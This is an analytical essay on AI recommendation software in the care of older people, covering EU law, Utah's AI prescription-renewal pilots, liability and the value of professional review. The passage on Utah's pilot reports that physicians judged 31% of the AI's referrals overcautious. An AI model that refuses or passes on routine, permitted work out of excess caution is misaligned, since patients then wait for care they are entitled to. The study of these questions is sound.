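Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of AI's role in a decision about them, but only for certain uses that the Act lists in an annex. These include public authorities' decisions on who may receive essential benefits and services, including health care. Being a medical device does not in itself put a system on that list. The woman could demand an explanation if an authority used a listed system to cut her home care, but Article 86 would probably not help her if a nurse dismissed a proposal about her sleeping pill.

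Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Programs that only follow rules written by people may fall outside the AI Act, but the device rules still cover them if they have a medical purpose.

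### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing whether AI can act without a clinician's prior approval. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend specific rules for a limited time so that companies can try out a product. In October 2025, the office and the state licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews existing prescriptions.

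The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a prescription network, and asks her about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to handle controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

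Many common sleeping pills are controlled substances in the United States, so the system probably could not renew the woman's prescription. It could not advise her to come off the pills either, because that would change her treatment, and the system can act alone only to continue what a doctor started. For an older person with ten medicines, the risk may lie in these renewals, since a doctor can use a renewal to ask whether she still needs the drug. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board made a similar objection, arguing that renewals require reassessment, for instance to adjust doses and check for side effects.

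Eleven of the board's 14 members asked Utah in April 2026 to suspend the pilot, and the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of supervision. In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the physician reviews it soon afterwards, and in Phase Three, physicians check only a random sample. The state argued that the pilot was safe because it was still in Phase One. This answers the objection for now, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the later phases are acceptable.

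In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the programme as working without physician involvement, but also reported that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. About three months after the launch, a status notice from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, confirmed that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request and said the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. So far, the system is closer to sending AI recommendations to professionals than its reputation suggests.

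TechTarget also reports that in the first five months, the AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a physician was not yet ready to renew. In Phase Three, most of those renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. Physicians also considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

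These figures measure agreement, not safety. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so both would miss a kidney problem that the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this weakness by examining whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. The question matters most for older patients, who tend to have longer medical histories and more medicines to remember.

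HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from its list. The original agreement ran for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to another 12. Utah has announced three more pilots, including one by Nolla Health that lets AI choose acne treatments. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are sent, and then spot-checks at least a tenth each month.

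A second pilot, by August AI, is closer to the needs of older people. It covers renewals of long-term medicines for stable adults. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), prescribers will at first review renewals before they reach the patient and later switch to checking them afterwards. In the third pilot, AI drafts pelvic floor exercise plans, which physical therapists review in the initial phase.

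A state cannot suspend federal law, and the agreement with Doctronic leaves federal requirements in force. An AI that approves renewals for patients is hard to fit into the exemption for advice to professionals. However, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore seems to depend on FDA not intervening, and a later administration could change that.

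### Who answers for harm

A common argument for the professional route is that a named person must answer for what happens to the patient. If a nurse accepts a bad proposal and the woman falls, the woman can complain to the licensing board, which can restrict or withdraw the nurse's licence. She can also sue for negligence, and the nurse's or employer's insurance may pay. A program has no licence or professional duty, so on the direct route the woman would have to bring a claim against the company and show, for example, that its product was defective or its warnings were inadequate.

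Utah's pilots show that a state can keep some of these protections without the others. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, so insurance does not require a human decision-maker. Professional discipline is harder to replace when an AI makes the decision. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) names a human prescriber for the renewals but rules out disciplining a prescriber who only lent their name in reliance on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient. Injured patients keep their legal remedies against the company.

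Michelle Mello of Stanford thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an AI error injures someone, TechTarget reports. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* mentions clearer liability provisions in the agreement with August AI, so the state appears to have acted on this concern. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that its prescriptions carry a clinician's name although no person writes them, so a name on a prescription is weak evidence that a person made the decision.

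American product liability law gives companies a further reason to address professionals. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker that adequately warns the prescribing doctor generally does not have to warn the patient too. Courts reason that the doctor understands the drug's risks, knows the patient, and controls access to the drug. They have made exceptions where this does not hold, such as in some mass vaccination cases where no doctor considered the individual patient.

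Courts have extended the doctrine to medical devices that doctors prescribe or implant, so a software maker could try to rely on it. Several limits would probably apply:

- The doctrine concerns warnings. It would not excuse a program that confused two residents' records.
- The warnings must be adequate. A maker that never told the nurse how often its program errs has given her nothing to weigh or pass on.
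- The intermediary must be able to reduce the risk. A physician who can change the prescription fits this description. An aide who may neither assess the resident nor depart from the plan does not.
- On the direct route there is usually no intermediary, and the company would have to warn the older person herself in words that she can understand.

A professional intermediary protects the manufacturer less under European law. A 2024 directive, which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person for a defect even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a nurse failed to notice that a recommendation was wrong, the manufacturer would still owe the injured older person the same amount, though the nurse might also be liable.

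### When the accountable person has little control

The accountability argument depends on the assumption that the professional could have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish questions this assumption in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on pilot error.

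The aide with the call recommender could end up in the same position if a colleague forgets to enter a resident's fall, the aide follows the incorrect ranking that results, and the resident falls again. The aide was on duty and her name is in the record, while the colleague and the designers who allowed the omission are harder to identify.

Elish's argument rests on a small number of accidents, so it shows how blame can shift to an operator but not how often this happens in care. It also applies much more to some care recommenders than to others. A pharmacist who receives a proposal to reduce a patient's dose of sleeping pills may have days to read her record, speak to her and call her doctor, so it is reasonable to hold him responsible for a careless decision. It is less reasonable to hold a nurse responsible when she receives an alert about a possible infection during a busy night, and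 hardly reasonable to hold staff responsible in Australia's aged-care assessments, where they are not allowed to overrule the software's result.

Experiments with potential jurors suggest how American courts might assign liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice had a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected a recommendation for unusual care and gave standard care instead saw no similar reduction in risk.

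In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rate could weaken this effect.

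Both studies suggest that a nurse faces less legal risk if she agrees with the program. If she rejects advice that turns out to be right, the rejected proposal is evidence against her, whereas if she accepts bad advice, she may be able to say that the program recommended it. The professional route depends on her rejecting bad advice, but fear of liability could lead her to accept proposals she doubts, and the older person would then lose the benefit of the review.

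The evidence for this is indirect. Participants in the two studies judged short written cases about physicians, without the deliberation and expert testimony of a trial, and neither study concerned a nurse or a care home. Many real claims also settle before a jury hears them. The results do not show that clinicians change their behaviour in response to jurors' views, which a nurse may not know.

Some American operators of homes for older people have adopted the accountability argument as policy. Senior Housing News, a trade publication, described three operators' rules in 2026. Joe Jedlowski, who heads Distinctive Living, said that employees whose name is attached to a decision "still have to own the outcome". Ryan Person of Priority Life Care said that AI informs decisions but does not make care decisions. Solera Senior Living is exploring cameras that could help document the giving of medicines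 and alert a technician to possible problems, but it wants care staff and supervisors to remain responsible for all medication management.

These policies have hardly been tested in care. Distinctive Living does not currently use predictive AI, Priority Life Care uses AI mainly for reports and office work, and Solera is still developing its tools. It is easy to tell an employee to take responsibility for a report she can reread before sending, but an aide who receives 30 alerts in a shift cannot examine each one the same way.

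Such a policy also does not settle who pays damages, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, whatever the staff handbook says about ownership. The policy is therefore likely to affect mainly whom the operator disciplines after an error. Such discipline is fair only if the employee could see the basis for the recommendation, had time to check it, and was free to reject it without having to justify herself every time. Jedlowski's requirement of "qualified human oversight" for clinical decisions partly meets these conditions, but he does not specify how much time the qualified person gets.

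## How professional review is meant to prevent harm

Making a nurse responsible for the recommendations she accepts protects the older person only if she can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Supporters of sending recommendations to professionals argue that she can, because she has information about the person that the software lacks. They add that older people need this check more than most patients do, because the same mistake can do more harm to a frail person.

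Research on prediction gives some reason to doubt that professionals know better. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, point out that researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple formulas often predict outcomes better than experts. They then examined whether experts might still have useful information that a formula lacks, by studying how emergency physicians decided which patients with bleeding in the digestive tract to admit to hospital. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts about each one. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups with identical facts, and therefore identical scores, and found signs that, within these groups, physicians still tended to admit the patients who later fared badly. A physician who can do that must be using other information, such as what she saw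 when she examined the patient.

The score was about as accurate as the physicians overall, so an expert who is no more accurate than the software can still add useful knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which applies a similar test to emergency patients with the same condition, treats such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient, since someone still has to find a way to use it. Most of the 669 groups were also too small to show which patients benefit from a physician's opinion. These physicians had met their patients, whereas a nurse reading proposals on a screen may not have seen the resident that day.

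### What staff may know that the software does not

A program relies on what someone has entered, so it will be slow to detect that a resident has stopped eating in the past two days. Moore, Glogowska and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people*, interviewed 25 UK care home staff about such recent decline. Staff said the changes were sometimes subtle and that noticing them required knowing the resident well. Some residents had their own warning signs, such as a flushed face or a painful neck. Many participants thought carers without clinical training were best placed to notice them because they spent the most time with residents. *Recognising and responding to acute deterioration in care home residents*, a review of earlier studies, describes staff who relied more on instinct than on structured tools.

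Interviews show how confident staff are, but not how often their hunches are right. Moore's participants found it hard to tell real decline from an "off day" in residents whose condition varies, such as some people with severe dementia. Those who decided to watch and wait did so for a few hours to three days before seeking clinical help.

Older people's illnesses often lack the usual symptoms. In *Delirium in Older Patients With COVID-19 Presenting to the Emergency Department*, 28% of 817 patients aged 65 or over arrived with delirium, or sudden confusion, and 37% of those had no typical sign such as cough or fever. A rule that requires a fever would miss them. *Emergency Presentations With Nonspecific Complaints* (Karakoumis, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) reports that up to 20% of older emergency patients have only vague complaints, such as weakness or exhaustion, and that studies found an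 acute illness in 51% to 59% of patients with such complaints. *GIST of the stomach masquerading as recurrent falls in an older adult* gives other examples, including appendicitis without fever and heart attacks with little or no chest pain.

This supports professional review less than it may seem, because professionals misread these patients too. *Evaluation of a care pathway for older adults presenting with nonspecific complaints* notes that emergency staff tend to underestimate how urgent such cases are and that a high proportion are misdiagnosed. The care home staff in Moore's study commonly suspected a urinary tract infection when a resident declined, much like the staff UTI Decide was designed for. Knowing how a resident normally behaves gives a nurse an advantage over the software, but a nurse who is new to the ward lacks that knowledge and may make the same mistake as the program.

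Software is probably better at checking for interactions between medicines, since it can compare a long list of drugs with every known interaction in seconds. But *Adverse drug reactions in older adults* (Zazzara, Palmer and colleagues, 2021) attributes older people's higher risk of adverse reactions to having several diseases, frailty, and changes in how an ageing body processes drugs, as well as to the number of medicines they take. Fixed rules account for only part of this. Many programs use the STOPP/START criteria, a list of medicines that older people should generally stop or start. In *Majority of drug-related problems identified during medication review*, 81% of the problems that pharmacists found were unrelated to these criteria, and most did not call for stopping, replacing or adding a drug. A pharmacist who only accepts or rejects the software's proposals would miss many of these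 problems.

Staff at the bedside can see more easily than someone reading a record whether a resident can still swallow tablets or walk to the bathroom. According to *Critical nursing and health care aide behaviors*, experienced aides could tell normal daily variation in swallowing and walking from the start of a resident's final decline. *Exploring a Nursing Home-Specific, Interdisciplinary, Function-Focused, Communicative Framework* reports that care helpers who stay close to a resident day and night often notice subtle changes while the person walks or eats. A new tablet may suit a resident's diagnosis but still be unsafe if she has begun to choke on her food.

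Advice can also conflict with the goals of care, which are what treatment should achieve for the person, such as a longer life or comfort in the last weeks. In *Challenges in recognizing and discussing changes in a resident's condition*, a member of a nursing team described lying awake because she still had to give medication to a resident who could no longer eat. A program with access only to the prescription might have reminded her to give the next dose. The National Council on Aging, in reports summarised by ConsumerAffairs in 2026, warns that a system may choose what looks safe or efficient without accounting for a person's preferences, culture or tolerance for risk. But a nurse knows only what the older person or her family has told her about these preferences, and she may let her own caution override them.

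The evidence on faulty records is more direct, because it comes from software that gives advice about older patients' medicines. *Hospital physicians’ and older patients’ agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations* (Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch hospital where a physician and a pharmacist checked the software's recommendations against each patient's medical record and discarded more than half. They discussed 371 of the rest with 139 patients and their hospital physicians, and learned that 13%, or about 48, were irrelevant because the records were out of date. The two reviewers had access to the full record but found these errors only through those conversations.

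One of those people was the patient, and some patients explained that they had already tried to stop a stomach medicine without success. Most disagreements about sleeping pills and similar sedatives arose because the patient did not want to stop. The usual reasons were that she had taken the drug for a long time without side effects or felt dependent on it. Dependence is a good reason to reduce the dose more slowly, but it does not make the advice wrong. The software may have no entry for dependence.

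Aides, pharmacists and the patient each hold part of the knowledge that justifies professional review. A nurse who reviews a proposal without speaking to any of them may have little more information than the program had.

### Why the same error can hurt a frail person more

*An Overview of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* describes frailty as a state in which the body recovers poorly from stress, and estimates that between a quarter and half of people over 85 are frail. A new drug or a minor infection can leave a frail person who was walking and speaking normally bedridden or hallucinating. An unnecessary sedative may make a younger patient drowsy for a morning, but a frail patient who takes it may fall on the way to the bathroom, break a hip and never live at home again.

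In large studies, frail people consistently come to harm more often, though these studies do not quite show that a given mistake hurts them more. *Frailty in randomized controlled trials of glucose-lowering therapies for type 2 diabetes* pools trials that measured frailty on an index of how many health problems a person has. A rise of 0.1 on the index was associated with 44% more adverse events, about twice as many serious ones and 20% more episodes of low blood sugar. These figures cover people regardless of which treatment they received, so much of the difference may come from the illnesses themselves.

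*Prevalence of heart failure pharmacotherapy utilisation, frailty and adverse drug events* is more specific to medicines. Among hospital patients over 75 with heart failure, 30% of those at low risk of frailty had an adverse drug event, compared with 54% at intermediate risk and 84% at high risk. But the high-risk patients stayed in hospital for 20 days on average instead of 8, so there was more time for adverse events to occur and for staff to record them.

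Some results are weaker. *The Influence of Frailty on Pharmacotherapy Adherence and Adverse Drug Reactions*, a small study of older psychiatric patients, found no significant link between frailty and adverse reactions, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong one (odds ratio 1.6, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.1). *The association between the degree of frailty and the risk of hospital-related adverse events* found that harm among older emergency admissions became more common with increasing frailty but dipped slightly among the most severely frail, perhaps because people who hardly move have fewer falls. How much frailty adds to the harm therefore depends on the error. For example, a sedative is unlikely to make a bedridden man fall, but it could make him choke.

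Recommendations may also be wrong more often for frail people. *Efficacy and safety of pharmacotherapy for Alzheimer’s disease* notes that drug trials seldom include frail older patients and that medical guidelines often ignore frailty. A program that follows such a guideline correctly can still give advice that nobody has tested on frail people.

### A simple model of review

Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong, how well the reviewer recognises its errors, and what each kind of mistake costs. A simple formula combines these. The average value of a recommendation that goes through a reviewer is

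(1 − p)(1 − r)B − p(1 − c)H − D

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong for the person.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects.
- r is the false rejection rate, the share of good recommendations that the reviewer rejects.
- B is the benefit to the person when someone follows a good recommendation.
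- H is the harm to the person when someone follows a wrong one.
- D is the delay cost, the average loss per recommendation because the person has to wait for the review.

A share p of the recommendations are wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of these, and each one she misses does harm H. The rest are good. She rejects a share r of them, and each one she approves brings benefit B. A rejected recommendation counts as zero because the person's care stays as it was.

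Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A selective reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 30% of the good ones, so 630 good and 40 wrong recommendations take effect. A blanket rejecter turns down 90% of both kinds, so 90 good and 10 wrong ones take effect. An older person deciding alone rejects 20% of the wrong recommendations and 40% of the good ones, and so follows 540 good and 80 wrong ones. The table gives the total value of each arrangement in units of B, ignoring delay, for four assumptions about how harmful a wrong recommendation is.

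| Who decides | Good followed | Wrong followed | H = 2B | H = 5B | H = 8B | H = 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all advice takes effect) | 900 | 100 | 700 | 400 | 100 | −300 |
| Selective reviewer | 630 | 40 | 550 | 430 | 310 | 150 |
| Older user alone | 540 | 80 | 380 | 140 | −100 | −420 |
| Blanket rejecter | 90 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 10 | −30 |

The selective reviewer does better than the user however harmful bad advice is, because she lets through more good advice and less bad. The blanket rejecter does better than the user only if 90B − 10H > 540B − 80H, which simplifies to 70H > 450B. A wrong recommendation would therefore have to do more than about 6.4 times as much harm as a good one does good.

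Even then, the blanket rejecter hardly justifies review. She rejects good and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so she only reduces the software's effect to a tenth. Letting all the advice take effect would be better than her review if H/B is below 9, and switching the software off would be better if it is above 9. A nursing home could truthfully report that she catches 90% of the program's errors, so a catch rate means little without the false rejection rate. Real reviewers seem to be more discriminating. In the same European trial as the Dutch study, Sallevelt and colleagues found that acceptance ranged from 2.5% to 75.8% across the ten most frequent types of proposal.

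Compared with letting every recommendation through, the selective reviewer prevents 60 harms but loses 270 benefits, so she helps only if H is more than 4.5 times B. Reminders to drink water probably fall below that threshold, while changes to heart medicines may well be above it. If H is more than 15.75 times B, the 40 errors she misses outweigh the 630 good recommendations she passes, and it would be safer not to use the software.

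Delay can also make the selective reviewer do worse than the user. If H is 5B and the user acts at once, the reviewer's advantage of 290B disappears when waiting causes a loss of more than 0.29B per recommendation. The woman with the sleeping pill has taken it for years and loses little by waiting another three days, but someone with an infection could lose far more in that time.

Frailty strengthens the case for review if it raises the harm of wrong advice (H) more than the benefit of good advice (B). When H rises from 5B to 8B, the older user's decisions go from helpful on balance to harmful, while the selective reviewer's remain clearly helpful. But frailty can also raise B. A fall is more dangerous for a frail woman, so she gains more from stopping a drug that makes her unsteady. If H and B both double, the ranking stays the same, and each missed good recommendation loses twice as much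 benefit.

The model counts only the advice that the software gives, so it leaves out problems that the software never raises but a professional might find by examining the person. It also uses averages for B and H, even though one fatal error can outweigh hundreds of small benefits.

### When review helps

A reviewer adds information only if she rejects wrong recommendations at a higher rate than good ones. She is much better able to do this if she knows something that the software does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) measures the overlap between human and AI information as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. The greater this share, the less the AI can add to the human's judgement. By the same reasoning, a nurse whose information all comes from the software's own data has little to add to the software.

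The paper illustrates the value of separate evidence with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the probability that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on independent evidence, it rises to 83.1%. But if both draw on the same test result in the same way, the physician's flag adds nothing and the probability remains 6.5%.

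People tend to overlook that they and the AI share evidence, so they take agreement as confirmation, a mistake called correlation neglect. In Amin's model, a person who makes this mistake counts the same evidence twice and can make worse decisions with a weak AI than with none. A nurse makes it if she reads "recent fall" in the record, sees that the program recommends stopping the sleeping pill because of that fall, and feels doubly sure.

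A reviewer who sees only the software's data can still catch some errors by reasoning better, such as a guideline that makes no sense for a dying patient. But she cannot discover that a medication list is out of date by rereading it. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the example result from wrong records that look correct. The selective reviewer rejects these 50 at the same 30% rate as good advice. She still catches 60% of the other 50, so her overall catch rate falls from 60% to 45%. At H = 5B, her review is then worth 355B, less than the 400B from letting everything through.

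The reviewer also has to know what information the software did and did not use. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) points out that people often do not know this. A nurse who wrongly assumes that the program took last night's fall into account may accept its advice instead of correcting it. A dated list of the entries the program used would help her more than a general statement about its accuracy.

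It also matters whether the reviewer and the software make mistakes in the same cases. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who knows her own reliability but not the AI's. They prove that she can use the AI's predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement if the predictions are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors do not tend to coincide with hers. If the errors do tend to coincide, the guarantee requires a better AI, a less accurate human, or both. If she fully knew the AI's reliability, she could benefit from any new information it provided.

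When Byun and Wilder compared predictions by people and large language models in forecasting and social science, their errors tended to coincide. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not consistently remove it. These tasks are very different from nursing, but an illness without its usual symptoms could easily lead a program and a nurse to make the same mistake. If a resident with pneumonia has no fever and is merely quiet, they may both miss the pneumonia.

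Review also takes time. At five minutes each, 1,000 recommendations would take about 83 hours to review, and the model does not include this time. The Dutch team took a structured medication history before running the software, then checked its proposals and discussed them with the patient and the physician. Few homes could do this for every alert, so most may have to reserve careful review for advice that could do serious harm.

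Finding a competent reviewer can be difficult because the person who knows the resident may not know the drug. Some hospital physicians in the Dutch study did not feel qualified to change medicines outside their specialty, and decisions on 21% of the recommendations went to the patient's general practitioner (GP). The hospital informed the GP only by written report, which Huibers and colleagues admit was easy to miss, so a good recommendation could go unread and have no effect. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* calls for trained physicians or pharmacists who can explain or qualify the software's advice in individual cases. In a nursing home, such a pharmacist would still have to ask the aide for facts about the resident, such as whether they can swallow.

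Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse, and fear of liability can discourage refusal even when the rules allow it. But a reviewer who is free to refuse may also do so out of habit. *Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care*, a trial with GPs, reports that common reasons for not following the software were that the current prescription seemed beneficial and that earlier changes had gone badly. Either reason could reflect knowledge of the patient or reluctance to change anything. Still, if staff are not allowed to refuse, c and r are both zero, every error gets through, and the review only adds delay.

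## How often clinicians act on advice about older patients, and what it changes

Much of the evidence on how clinicians respond to advice they are free to refuse comes from medication alerts. These warnings appear while a doctor is ordering a drug, for instance because the dose is too high or the drug interacts with another on the patient's list. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. The system logs each choice, so hospitals can easily count overrides, but it is much harder to find out how many were appropriate or whether the patients were better off.

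### Override rates

Override rates vary widely. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts about inpatients in 2020. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, analysed 46,212 medication alerts and found much lower override rates of 22% in emergency care, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients. It contrasts these with rates of 49% to 96% in other studies.

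The two Saudi figures probably differ partly because they cover different alerts. All the alerts in Medina concerned interactions between drugs, whereas the larger sample also included many about doses above the maximum. A doctor can correct an excessive dose by entering a smaller one, but avoiding an interaction may mean giving up a drug the patient needs.

How often clinicians override alerts also varies with their specialty and the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but the rate was 4% in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology. Perhaps an emergency doctor who prescribes a painkiller for a few days can switch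 to another more easily than a rheumatologist whose patient has had joint pain for years. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and about 4% (37 of 949) otherwise.

None of these studies focused on older people. The patients in the painkiller study had a median age of about 55. Older patients take more drugs and so probably trigger more alerts, but these figures do not show whether their doctors override a larger share of those alerts.

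### Appropriate and mistaken overrides

Physicians may partly follow advice even when the system logs an override. In Medina, the most common reasons they gave for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they all did so, they dismissed only about 37% of the alerts outright. But "will monitor" may also be the quickest way to close the window, so someone would have to check whether physicians who chose it later ordered the blood test.

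Another reason for overriding alerts in Medina was that the patient had already tolerated the drugs. This is a good reason to override an allergy alert if the patient has since taken the same drug without a reaction. It is a weaker reason to override a painkiller alert, because stomach or kidney damage can develop slowly. It is weaker still for an 85-year-old whose kidneys work less well than when she first took the drug.

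Other alerts should never have appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds physicians to verify a patient's home medicines when they open the task before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another prompts nurses to request a suicide assessment because the patient's general problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the admission, and gives them no way to act on the alert directly. A nurse who closes such an alert has made no error but still raises the hospital's override rate.

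To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers can ask experts to compare each decision with set criteria using the patient's records, but the result depends on what the records contain. If a doctor had a good reason but did not write it down, the experts may count the override as a mistake. If the record is wrong, the experts may make the same mistake as the software. OPERAM, the European trial that included the Dutch hospital with the outdated records, was a chance to learn more from what doctors and patients said. But Huibers and colleagues explain that only the Dutch hospital systematically recorded doctors' and patients' reasons for disagreeing with recommendations. For the other hospitals, nobody can say how many of the rejected recommendations were wrong for the patient.

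The override rate alone does not show whether the software gives bad advice or doctors ignore good advice. In an invented example, two hospitals' software each produces 1,000 alerts, and the doctors at each hospital override 920 of them. At the first hospital, 900 alerts are wrong for the patient, and the doctors override all of these and 20 of the 100 good ones. At the second, only 100 alerts are wrong, but the doctors override 92% of all alerts without reading them, including 828 of the 900 good ones. A low override rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from good alerts or from doctors who accept alerts without checking them.

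### Alert fatigue and nurses' time

Clinicians who start out responding to alerts like those at the first hospital can come to respond like those at the second. Alert fatigue means that clinicians pay less attention to warnings because they get too many, or because too few of the warnings matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the occasional alert that could have prevented harm. It notes that decision support has been associated with up to 81% fewer medication errors in hospitals, but that override rates, which can exceed 90%, offset this benefit. Adding poor alerts to a system can therefore make its good alerts less useful.

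Alerts also take time. Suppose a nursing home with 60 residents installs software that produces two alerts per resident each day, and a nurse needs three minutes to read each one, look in on the resident and record her decision. The 120 alerts then take six hours a day. If the home has one registered nurse on duty around the clock, that is a quarter of its registered-nurse time. If nurses override nine in ten alerts, more than five of the six hours go to alerts that change nothing, though a nurse may notice something else while she is in the room.

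She could cut the total to one hour by spending 30 seconds on each alert. But then she could hardly visit the residents, and she would lose the information that gives her an advantage over the software. Making the software less sensitive would also save time, but it would miss some residents who are getting worse. A third option is to monitor only high-risk residents, as Trilogy does.

Many nursing homes have little nursing time to spare. Skilled Nursing News reports that American homes still struggle to recruit and keep registered nurses, partly because hospitals compete for them and residents need more complex care. The Wisconsin operator Care and Rehab is shortest of registered nurses and cooks, and is recruiting abroad. It also saves time by using AI to find the important details in long hospital referral records. Whether software saves nurses time overall depends on which tasks it does.

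Some staff do not use a program at all, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Fossum, Ehnfors and colleagues (2011), in *An Evaluation of the Usability of a Computerized Decision Support System*, interviewed 25 nursing staff from four nursing homes in southern Norway about a program for preventing and treating pressure ulcers and malnutrition. Five staff also tested the program. Participants named lack of training, resistance to computers and poor integration with the homes' electronic records as barriers, though staff who were comfortable with computers liked the program. Fewer nurses are probably uneasy with computers today, but a program separate from the residents' records would still mean extra work. If an aide never opens the program, the log shows no override even though the recommendations had no effect.

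### Trials of software for medication reviews

An alert concerns a single order, but other programs check a patient's whole medication list and produce a report with several recommendations. Researchers have tested such programs in large trials with older patients. The five trials below tested programs that used fixed rules, mainly the STOPP/START criteria and similar guidelines, so their results may not apply to machine learning or to advice about anything other than medicines.

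SENATOR tested the simplest arrangement, in which hospital doctors received a software report and were free to ignore it. In six European hospitals, 1,537 older patients with several diseases received either usual care or usual care plus the report. Doctors carried out about 15% of the recommendations. Within 14 days, 24.5% of patients in the software group and 24.8% in the comparison group had an adverse drug reaction. *The MedSafer Study* (McDonald, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews from SENATOR that linked the low uptake to competing work and a reluctance to take sole responsibility for an older person's medicines. Some of the advice was also badly timed. An older person who suddenly stops a sleeping pill during an acute illness may suffer withdrawal, so a doctor may agree that the patient should come off it but refuse to start that week.

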